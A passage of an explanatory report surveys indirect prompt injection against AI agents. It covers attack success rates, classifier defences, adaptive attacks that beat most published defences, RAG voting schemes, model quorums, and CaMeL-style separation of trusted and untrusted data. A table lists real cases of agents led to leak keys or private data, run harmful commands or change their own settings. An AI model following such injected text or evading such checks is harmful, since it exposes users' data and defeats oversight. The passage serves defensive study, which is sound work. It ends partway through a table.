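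The number of malicious examples rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the underlying counts, this increase does not show how likely an agent is to encounter one. The search could also miss examples with unusual wording, and the archive leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. Above all, the search counted attempts rather than agents that followed the instructions, so it does not measure harm.

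Other reports suggest that attackers are becoming more organised. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several websites, which its researchers took as a sign of shared tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. By August, criminals were developing tools for injection attacks on AI agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

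### How often the attacks succeed

AI companies now publish success rates for indirect prompt injection. VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for an agent that operates a computer through its screen. OpenAI's system card gives results for GPT-6 Astra against the company's own automated attacks and against 1,810 attacks assembled by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security.

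| Agent or model | Measure | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's screen-operating agent | One attempt, without safeguards | 17.8% |
| Anthropic's screen-operating agent | Within 200 attempts, without safeguards | 78.6% |
| Anthropic's screen-operating agent | Within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's attacks, average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's attacks, average per attempt | 0.21% |
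| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The tests used different tasks and attacks, so only rows from the same test are comparable. Both OpenAI comparisons show a large improvement in one generation of models. In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

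Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. The measured success rate against the screen-operating agent was 78.6 per cent after 200 attempts. With an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success per attempt, it would have reached 98 per cent within 20, so the agent probably resisted some attacks much more reliably than others. Even a low success rate per attempt can produce many successes across many agents. If 10,000 agents read a page and each had a 0.21 per cent chance of following its hidden instruction, about 21 would follow it.

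These figures come from tests and do not estimate how often agents are compromised in use, a point that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* makes about the OpenAI results. Most of the hidden instructions Google found on the web were much cruder than the attacks in such tests. But a determined attacker may do better than the tests suggest. OpenAI generated its attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used in training, so Astra had already encountered attacks from a similar source. Gray Swan's attacks came from competitions held earlier in 2026 and were not adapted to Astra.

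OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of indirect-injection scenarios against GPT-5.1, an older model, while human testers succeeded in 13 per cent. Anyone relying on the human tests would have greatly underestimated the risk.

Hidden instructions also work better than open ones. According to TechRepublic, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks, in which a user openly tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect attacks, in which the instructions are hidden, succeeded about 75 times as often. In another OpenAI test, an agent came across a simulated message board containing instructions to, for example, disclose private information. Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs. Astra never followed them, although it engaged with the board in 27 per cent of runs.

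Gavish, who works on AI security at Google, does not expect a permanent solution, because models, their tools and the content they read all keep changing. A taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the United States' standards institute, and a list of risks from OWASP, a software-security organisation, give developers a common vocabulary. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang cite both, and argue that developers must also ask where untrusted content entered the system and how much authority the model had at that point.

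### Language models that supervise physical controllers

Some language models now influence physical plants. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes using the model as a slow supervisor while a fast, verified controller keeps the plant stable. For the tank, the pump rule would still run every minute, while a language model might read maintenance notes once an hour and adjust the target depth.

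Du and Chan translate the model's weaknesses into familiar control problems. The time it takes to answer acts as a delay. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last setting, as it would after losing a message. They treat a wrong answer, or hallucination, as a disturbance of limited size:

θ = θ* + δ, with P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

Here θ is the setting the model returns, θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. β(ε) is an upper limit on the probability that δ is larger than ε. If a small change in the setting can cause only a proportionately small change in the command, a limit on δ also limits the error in the command. In the tank, a target 10 centimetres too high raises the pump command by 10 per cent of full power, and the water settles about 7 centimetres too high.

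This lets engineers apply existing stability theory, but Du and Chan call the result a design template, not a theorem. They identify the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. The limit on δ is also harder to justify under attack. Someone who hides an instruction in the maintenance notes influences the error, so a probability estimated from the model's ordinary mistakes no longer applies.

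### Stable but unsafe

A language model may also set the controller's gains, the numbers that determine how strongly it reacts to a deviation. *Stable but Unsafe* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) uses the term "parameter channel" for the path that carries gains, targets and similar settings from an AI agent to a controller. An attacker could replace a gain on its way to the controller, or use indirect prompt injection to make the agent issue a harmful one. Authentication can expose the replacement but not the injection, because the agent itself sends the harmful gain through the proper channel with a valid signature.

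A residual test does not detect either attack if the estimator receives the same commands as the plant. The altered gain changes the pump command, but the channels carry that command and the sensor readings unaltered. The estimator uses the same command in its prediction, and the water responds as predicted.

An obvious safeguard is to reject any gain that would make the loop unstable. For a linear plant with commands u[k] = −Lx̂[k], where L contains the gains and x̂[k] is the estimated deviation from the target, the condition is

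ρ(A − BL) < 1

The spectral radius ρ is the size of the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If it is below 1, every deviation eventually dies away. For the tank's pump rule, A − BL is 0.9 − 0.2 × 1, or 0.7. A gain of 9 gives −0.9, so the loop is still stable, but it takes a long time to settle. Water 5 centimetres too high would be 4.5 centimetres too low a minute later and about 4 centimetres too high the minute after that.

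In a plant with more than one state variable, a deviation can also grow before it dies away. For example, a car's heading error may shrink steadily while it continues to push the car sideways. Both errors eventually disappear, but by then the car may have left its lane. Eslami and Yu measure this growth by

Γ = max over k of ‖(A − BL)ᵏ‖

which is the largest factor by which the overall deviation can grow on its way back to zero. For the tank, it is 1 whenever the loop is stable.

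Eslami and Yu simulated a vehicle's steering using four state variables. With the original gains, ρ was 0.854 and Γ was 3.07. After an attacker changed the gains, ρ was 0.908, so the loop still passed the stability test, but Γ was 244.3, or 79.5 times as large. The peak came one second after the change. They also proved that if an attacker can choose gains that bring ρ ever closer to 1, the stability test alone may not limit how large Γ can get.

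A real vehicle would not deviate by the full factor of 244, because its steering would reach its limits and the linear equations would stop applying. The factor is evidence that the altered gains are dangerous, but it does not predict how far the car would travel sideways. The simulated attacker also knew the vehicle's equations and original gains, and the study did not involve a language model, so it does not show how easily a prompt injection could produce such gains.

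In another simulation, the gains changed slightly every second. The loop remained stable for more than two minutes, and each new set of gains passed the stability test until the loop failed. Eslami and Yu suggest monitoring both the remaining stability margin and Γ, but they have not yet turned this into a tested detector.

### Robots that can read

In some robots, a model controls movement more directly. Du and Chan include vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into motor actions. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) uses the term physical AI for systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback.

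Such a robot can have both kinds of channel. Its joint angles follow equations of motion, so an engineer can predict them and check the residual. The text on a box in front of its camera follows no such equation and may affect what the robot does. Ignoring all text would be a poor solution, because the robot should handle a box labeled "fragile" more gently.

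## Detection, redundancy and robust training in AI agents

Developers of AI agents already use versions of three defences from control engineering. They screen what an agent reads, compare several sources, and train models to withstand attacks. In a physical plant, these defences rely on equations that predict the readings, on sensors that an attacker cannot falsify all at once, and on a limit on the size of each false change. An agent that reads web pages and email may have none of these.

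### Screening what the agent reads

An injection classifier is a small language model that reads each tool output before the agent does and scores how likely the output is to contain a hidden instruction. If the score is above a threshold, the software drops the output or stops the task. A classifier is the easiest defence to adopt because developers can add it without changing the agent.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared fifteen classifiers on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates office, travel and banking tasks, and τ-bench simulates customer service. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with instructions inserted, and has no agent. For the two agent benchmarks, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an attack or a language model, so any alarm on the tools' outputs was false.

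At their default thresholds, the classifiers flagged from none to over 90 per cent of these harmless outputs. One, PIGuard, gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had changed. Its false alarms would have stopped 60 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks.

Liu then set each threshold to give one false alarm per 100 harmless outputs and measured the share of injections each classifier caught:

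| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard was the best classifier on BIPIA but almost useless on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 BIPIA texts. It also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts instead of inside tool outputs. PIGuard detected 52.1 per cent of the τ-bench outputs that contained one of these instructions and 55.8 per cent of those that contained a new one, so having seen the wording did not help in an unfamiliar format. Liu found no text from the three benchmarks in the training data for Horizon-Labs, but it did include instructions planted in documents and tool outputs.

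One part of the control method, measuring false alarms, carries over to AI agents. An engineer can measure a residual test's false alarms by running the plant without an attack, and a developer can measure a classifier's by running it on the agent's own harmless tool outputs. Classifiers with few false alarms on one agent benchmark generally had few on the other. Their detection rates were much less consistent, and the developer has no equation for predicting which injections a classifier will miss.

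Even one false alarm per 100 outputs can be too many. If false alarms were independent, an agent that read 50 outputs per task would have to stop in about 40 per cent of its tasks.

### Checking actions against the task

Another kind of check tests whether the agent's action still serves the user's request. If the paper-ordering agent tried to email a confidential price agreement to a stranger, the email would fail this check because keeping 20 boxes in stock does not require it, even if the text that prompted it looked innocent. The input residual described earlier is similar, because it compares the actual command with the one the control law would give.

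Task Shield, which *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) uses for comparison, checks both the tool outputs and the agent's actions. Another method, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from something the agent read.

These checks work best when the request fully determines the action. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to pay Alice but doesn't provide her account number. The agent has to read the number from a tool, so even a legitimate payment depends on outside text. A check that tests only whether paying Alice fits the task would also accept a false account number.

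An engineer can calculate a linear controller's correct command from its control law, but an agent's developer usually has to ask a language model what the task requires. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that Task Shield still relies on the model's ordinary instruction-following. In tests of command-line agents, *No More, No Less* (2026) found that Task Shield's success depended on which model did the judging. Liu gave two general-purpose models the user's request and one tool output at a time, and asked whether the output was trying to make the assistant do something else. With one false alarm per 100 outputs, the models caught between 54 and 78 per cent of the injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did.

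### What adaptive attackers achieved

Liu's detection rates are upper limits because the attacks were fixed. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaking. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

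| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text in the prompt by how far to trust it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Compares two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |

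Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of tests, the participants together succeeded in every test, while an automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

These attackers had large computing budgets and, when attacking a classifier, could see its score after each attempt. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be broken, not how much it would cost, so their figures do not show how often a typical criminal would succeed.

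*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who learned only whether each attack had worked and had six rounds to improve it. When the agent used GPT-4o-mini, already an old model, the PIGuard defence stopped every fixed attack but let 28 per cent of the adaptive ones succeed. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.6 per cent of the adaptive attacks succeeded. PIGuard also removed so much harmless text that, even without an attack, the agents completed a quarter to a half fewer tasks.

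The success rate of the adaptive attacks also depended on how the user worded the request. With PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases when the request specified the whole action and in 54.2 per cent when it left the choice of action to outside text. For example, if the user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, an injected task can look like any other item.

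The defences that did best in these tests mostly restricted the agent's tool calls from outside the model. A separate study of whether models leak secrets, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), also found that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter written in ordinary code let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks.

In the tank, an attacker who evades the cumulative-sum test can shift the reading by only about 5 centimetres. An injection classifier sets no such limit on damage, because an injection that scores just below the threshold can cause the same tool call as one that scores far above it. Classifiers are still useful against crude attacks, which were most of what Google found on the web, but a developer cannot use a low score as evidence that a text is safe to act on.

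### Answering from each source separately

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model normally reads all the documents together, so an instruction in one can change how it treats the others.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model generate a separate answer from each document or small group of documents. It then combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of any one document.

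Suppose the paper-ordering agent reads ten web pages to find out which of two suppliers is cheaper, and one of the pages may be malicious. If six of the nine honest pages list supplier A as cheaper and three list supplier B, A leads by three. The malicious page can add at most one vote for B, so A still wins. In general, a majority vote is safe if the winner's lead among the honest answers is greater than the number of malicious pages. If all the honest pages agree, they only have to outnumber the malicious ones, as the thermometers did earlier.

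Answers in ordinary language are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" mean the same thing but don't match. One version of RobustRAG therefore counts how many answers contain each keyword, keeps the common keywords, and asks the model to answer again using only those. Suppose it keeps keywords that appear in at least three answers, and one page may be malicious. Keywords in three or more honest answers always stay and those in fewer than two never do, so the attacker can decide only whether to keep keywords that appear in exactly two honest answers. Xiang and colleagues try every combination of these to find the worst answer the attacker could cause.

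The main tests of RobustRAG allowed one malicious passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 per cent of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69 per cent for ordinary RAG. For 38 per cent of the questions, RobustRAG's answer was guaranteed to stay correct whatever the malicious passage contained. Ordinary RAG offered no such guarantee for any question. Across the tests, RobustRAG cut the success rate of actual attacks from over 90 per cent to about 10 per cent.

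The calculation starts from passages known to be honest and a known correct answer, so the 38 per cent measures the method's performance on a set of test questions. The calculation cannot certify an individual answer in use, because nobody then knows which passages are honest.

#### Finding documents that agree

Reducing answers to keywords loses information, especially in long answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original documents. It gets a separate answer from each one, uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions, and finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it picks the one with the higher-ranked search results. The main model then answers from those documents.

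This is similar to finding the plant state that contradicts the fewest sensors. Trying every set is slow in general, but practical for the 20 or fewer documents that such systems usually retrieve. If the contradiction checker made no mistakes, the method would find exactly the honest documents whenever fewer than half were malicious. With an imperfect checker, the proof covers cases where up to one fifth are malicious, provided there are enough documents and the checker's error rates are low.

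The rate at which the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between two honest answers must be below about 6 per cent with eight honest documents, and below about 0.6 per cent with 80. The checker Shen and colleagues used was wrong on about 9 per cent of ordinary test pairs and 30 per cent of deliberately difficult ones. Those figures include other kinds of mistake, so the checker may still meet this requirement, but that is doubtful for large collections. *PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a newer method of this kind, whose standard test has one malicious text among eight.

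The counting argument from control theory also applies to these systems, but it depends on how many sources an attacker can control. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have been improved over decades to keep manipulated pages out of their top results. This is less reassuring for an obscure question with few good pages. If one company runs four of ten sites, an operator should count those four as a single source, just as satellite receivers that one transmitter can mislead should count as one.

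Many of an agent's channels have no independent equivalent. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a particular file, the agent has only that file to read. The certificates also cover only the answer to a question, not the series of tool calls an agent may make after getting it.

### Quorums of models

A developer can also have several models review each proposed action, instead of comparing sources. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes such a system for agents that manage cloud computing. In one example, an agent with permission to delete old backups misunderstands a folder called "active" and deletes the only backups that could restore the database. Ordinary permission checks would allow the deletion.

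In He and Yu's system, the agent submits the proposed action and its evidence to a panel of models from different families, with roles such as security auditor or database administrator. The validators can read information but cannot change anything. Riskier actions need stronger approval, and some roles have a veto. He and Yu tested the system on 500 scenarios. A single validator approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe actions, and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. Reviews usually took 1.5 to 4 seconds. The safety results exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are probably where validators make the most mistakes.

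The benefit of a panel depends on its members making different mistakes. If two validators each wrongly approve a fraction p of unsafe actions, and their errors have correlation ρ, both approve a fraction

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two validators each approve 18.5 per cent of unsafe actions, both approve 3.4 per cent when their errors are independent and 11 per cent when the correlation between their errors is 0.5. When the correlation is 1, as with two copies of a model that always err together, both approve 18.5 per cent and the second validator adds nothing. He and Yu estimate the correlation from past decisions and test cases. When they have no good evidence about two models from the same family, they assume the correlation is high, possibly 1.

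An attacker can also make different models err together. The validators have to read the proposal and its evidence, and He and Yu warn that either may contain instructions aimed at the validators. The correlation between the models' errors could then be much higher under attack than the correlation measured on ordinary mistakes.

### Agents that agree on false evidence

Even validators that reason perfectly can be wrong if they all rely on the same false evidence. Al-Eryani showed this with a monitor that reads only messages between agents. The idea comes from a proposal for mobile-phone networks, in which each learned agent gets a trust score based on how well its reports match what the other agents expect.

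Al-Eryani simulated five such agents and falsified some of the measurements they used. Every agent correctly reported what those measurements implied, so the reports remained consistent. No trust score fell below 0.48, even though the network left its safe set at step 16 and reached 35 times the overload limit. In a separate test, one agent gave a wrong report, and its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. The monitor could therefore detect a mistaken agent, but not an attack that made the reports false while keeping them consistent.

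The simulation illustrates the earlier result that a monitor with no trusted channel cannot tolerate even one false channel. The agents in the simulation were not language models, but the argument depends only on what the monitor reads. Adding more agents or better models would not help. If the operator can show that some agents use measurements the attacker cannot reach, the monitor has trusted evidence, and the earlier 2q condition gives the number of false channels it can tolerate.

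The paper-ordering agent has the same problem if three other models check its orders against the spreadsheet that an attacker has edited, because all three can agree that the office needs more paper.

### Training models to rank instructions

*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for a model's failure to separate instructions from data. Developers try to prevent it by training the model to rank instructions by their source. The developer's standing instructions usually come first and the user's request second, while text from web pages and tools has no authority of its own. The training examples include conflicts between these sources, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked one. A model that had learned this perfectly would ignore the supplier's hidden instruction to write in rhyme but still use the prices on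 the same page.

A related method trains the model to ignore any instruction in the part of its input reserved for data. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, followed only 2 per cent of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. When Nasr and colleagues adapted the attacks to it, 96 per cent succeeded. Their attacks also succeeded against StruQ, an earlier version of the method, in every case they tried.

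Newer models resist injection much better. Ma and colleagues found that the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence. Against GPT-4o-mini, it succeeded 43 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on how much of the task the user had specified. OpenAI's own adaptive attacks, described earlier, also worked far less often on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor. None of these comparisons separates the effect of ranking instructions from the rest of the models' training.

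#### Whether training will keep improving

Earlier training failed because developers mostly used fixed collections of attacks or weak automated ones, which is a reason to expect further progress with stronger attacks. Nasr and colleagues note that image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when the training process searched for new attacks as the model changed. Similarly, the simulated robots' policies held up better when trained against a learned attacker than when trained on simpler false observations. Language-model developers can now train against automated attackers too, as OpenAI already does, and each better attacker provides better training material. Even if training can't guarantee protection, a lower success rate means that criminals need more attempts, which gives operators more chances to notice them.

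The main objection is that this robustness covers only the range of attacks used in training. For the robots, that range was set by a limit on how much an attacker could change each number in the observation. Web text has no comparable limit, so training cannot cover everything a page might contain. Human attackers have also succeeded where automated search failed, which suggests that the attackers currently used in training miss many attacks.

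Training a model to disregard outside text more strictly has a drawback too. The command-line agents in *No More, No Less* encountered both useful cues and irrelevant instructions while they worked. Defences that removed suspicious text led the agents to follow fewer irrelevant instructions, but also to miss useful cues and complete fewer tasks.

Ranking instructions by source also gives no clear answer when the user delegates authority. If the office manager asks the agent to follow the supplier's ordering instructions, the supplier's page has some of the manager's authority. The model then has to decide whether the manager meant it to follow an instruction to order in multiples of 50, or one to confirm the order by sending last year's invoices.

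## Permissions and separation of trusted from untrusted data in AI agents

A Simplex monitor keeps a plant safe even if the learned controller is unreliable, because neither the monitor nor the fallback controller depends on the learned one. Developers can protect an AI agent the same way, by letting the language model propose tool calls and having ordinary software outside the model decide which ones to carry out. For example, if the ordering software limits purchases to 40 boxes of paper a month, a hidden instruction to order 4,000 fails even if the model follows it.

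*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper first published in May 2026 by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several American universities and two security groups, argues that all agents need this kind of protection. It compares the model to a program running under an operating system, which has to stay secure even if the program is hostile. The model is therefore left out of the trusted computing base, the set of parts that must work correctly. This set includes the operating system, the written policy and a reference monitor, which permits or rejects each action according to the policy.

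The paper takes five principles from older work on computer security:

- **Least privilege:** a component gets only the permissions its task requires.
- **Complete mediation:** the monitor checks every request, and there is no way around it.
- **Secure information flow:** the system tracks where data came from and controls where it may go.
- **Tamper resistance:** nothing outside the trusted computing base, including the model, can change it.
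- **Allowance for human error:** the design expects people to misread permission prompts, write loose policies and introduce bugs.

Permission checks on single actions would not stop the paper-ordering agent in the earlier example from emailing the confidential price agreement to a rival supplier, because the agent is allowed to read the agreement and to email suppliers. An information-flow rule can allow both actions and still forbid sending anything derived from the agreement to anyone who is not a party to it.

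### Eleven attacks on real agents

The position paper lists the principles that eleven published attacks violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, so this table shows only the others.

| Agent or attack | What happened | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden prompt in a message made the assistant put private data into a link. | Least privilege, complete mediation |
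| Devin, exposed ports | A web page made a coding agent publish its own files online. | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | A web page made the same agent send out stored passwords and keys. | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT's memory | A document or website planted a lasting instruction that sent later conversations to an outside server. | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | A coding agent changed its own settings and could then run unauthorised commands. | Tamper resistance |
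| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led the user's browser to run a script that stole the login. | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained control codes that the user's terminal carried out. | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A web page led a browsing agent to copy personal data to the attacker's site. | Allowance for human error |
| Cursor | A support ticket made a code editor leak credentials. | Least privilege |
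| Claude Code | Hidden text in a code file made a coding agent send out secret keys. | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page persuaded an agent to run a harmful command. | Least privilege, allowance for human error |

In the Claude Code case, the software required the user's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places. It mistakenly let one network command run without approval, and that was enough to leak the keys.

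The table is better evidence that these weaknesses exist than of how common each one is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. The classification is also rough. For the Cursor attack, the table leaves out complete mediation and tamper resistance, which the paper includes in its description of the attack. And almost any harmful injection violates secure information flow, because it either lets untrusted text influence an action or sends private data out.

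### Planning before reading

One way to control information flow is to plan the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted, as in CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) illustrates this with a user who wants to send Bob the document Bob requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in the meeting notes.

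1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the notes and labels them with their source and with who may read them.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and returns the name and the address.
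4. The interpreter stores both and labels them as derived from the notes. The planning model never sees them.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the policy, which might allow only recipients the user trusts. If the address is not on the trusted list, the software can ask the user.

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to delete every file, the second model may produce output that follows it, but the model has no tools and the program has no step that deletes files. In control terms, the attacker can still falsify data but can no longer change the target or add commands.

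False data can still do harm. If someone has replaced Bob's address in the notes, the program runs as planned and tries to send the document to the wrong person. Only the policy check in the last step can stop it. In another example, from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an agent answers a stranger's email using Alice's private notes, and text in the email can make the second model quote the notes in its reply. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, but labels on the notes let the monitor block the reply.

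### The cost in completed tasks

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of tasks in its original AgentDojo evaluation. Later tests show that its completion rate depends heavily on whether the policy checks are on. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports three runs of CaMeL on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, without attacks. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with the policy checks off and 18 with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 with the checks off and 18 with them on.

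Across both models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded with the checks off and none of 588 succeeded with them on. The checks prevented few attacks in this test and reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. One reason they prevented so few is that in about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the plan would never contain, so separating the models was usually enough to stop it. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore weak evidence that a policy is good.

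Planning in advance can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which one agent delegates work to four others. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered only during the task that it needed an extra step. For example, if the stock spreadsheet has moved and a note gives its new location, an ordinary agent can open the file there, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for the move.

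The models whose performance drops least under CaMeL may also have the least need for its protection. In tests without CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1, but none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show GPT-5.5 is immune, because adaptive attackers in large tests have succeeded against every leading model evaluated. CaMeL's structural guarantee is most useful against attacks that benchmarks don't include.

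Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way. They constantly encounter pop-ups and changed layouts, so their plans need many branches. An attacker who can't add a branch may still influence which one the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that checks by other models had trouble telling fake cookie banners from real ones without blocking legitimate work.

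### Where the labels get lost

The guarantee holds only as long as the labels follow the data, and Garby and colleagues found a case where CaMeL's interpreter fails to ensure this. Suppose a program sets a variable to "rich", then changes it to "poor" if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the variable, so the interpreter leaves it labelled as public. The program can then send the word "rich" to anyone, revealing that the balance is high.

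Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator directed them. The user asked for a summary to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, but the orchestrator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a plan that included the attacker's email.

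They solve this by sending instructions and data separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction derived from a tool's output. On the multi-agent AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL on its own, and zero with the separate channels. Every attack that succeeded against the individually protected agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way.

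### SecureClaw: approving the exact request

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) lets the agent plan as it goes but controls what it can read and do. In the paper's example, an agent has to send an invoice to an approver. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the model only a reference number and a short summary with the vendor, amount and due date. Fixed rules, not a language model, produce the summary.

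The model then proposes sending the invoice to the approver. The gateway adds the user's identity and the session, and a policy engine approves or rejects that exact request. Only the executor, a separate program, can send email. It checks that the request still matches the approval and that the approval is unused, then retrieves the invoice and sends it. If the model changes the recipient after approval, the executor refuses the request. In tests with a fully compromised agent, the executor blocked all 25 attempts to misuse approvals and accepted all four legitimate requests.

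On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 31.5 to 0.64 per cent (4 of 629 attacks). It also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent. All four successful attacks used actions that the policy allowed. Three involved a wrong party or missing context, and one changed the wrong item in a workspace.

Checking the final action would not have been enough to protect private data. When Ma and Schmid kept the executor but gave the model the full data instead of reference numbers, private data leaked through messages between agents in 5 of 24 attacked runs. With the reference numbers, none leaked that way.

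### VIGIL: checking a plan before committing to it

CaMeL and SecureClaw mainly address untrusted content. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who supplies the tools and can put instructions in a tool's description, results or error messages. Lin and colleagues call these the tool stream. For example, a false error message might tell the agent to use a malicious backup tool.

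VIGIL first derives limits from the user's request, such as allowing payments only to merchants. It rewrites tool descriptions to remove commands, then has the agent plan several possible courses of action without carrying them out. A verifier rejects any that break the limits or are unnecessary for the request, and the agent acts only on one that passes.

In 959 tool-stream tests, attacks on agents defended by VIGIL succeeded 8.1 per cent of the time with Qwen3-max and 12.0 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 73.8 and 58.9 per cent without a defence. Removing VIGIL's verifier raised the rate with Qwen3-max to 45.1 per cent, so most of the protection depends on it. The verifier is itself a language model, and the tests used a fixed set of attacks. Adaptive attackers have defeated many other model-based defences, so a determined attacker could succeed more often than in these tests.

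VIGIL also often failed to complete the user's task under attack. It both completed the task and resisted the attack in only 27.5 per cent of cases with Qwen3-max and 18.5 per cent with Gemini, although no other defence in the comparison did better overall.

### Why the success rates are not comparable

SecureClaw's attack success rate of 0.64 per cent and VIGIL's of 8 to 12 per cent come from different attacks on different models. When Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 949 AgentDojo cases with instructions hidden in ordinary content, attacks succeeded 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the time. That is lower than SecureClaw's rate, but the models were also much stronger than GPT-4o-mini.

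In Lin and colleagues' tests, no attack in ordinary content succeeded against CaMeL, but 25 to 28 per cent of tool-stream attacks did. This is probably because CaMeL's planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted, so it can include an attacker's step in its plan.

The cost also varies between studies. The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Study | Model | No defence | CaMeL |
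|---|---|---|---|
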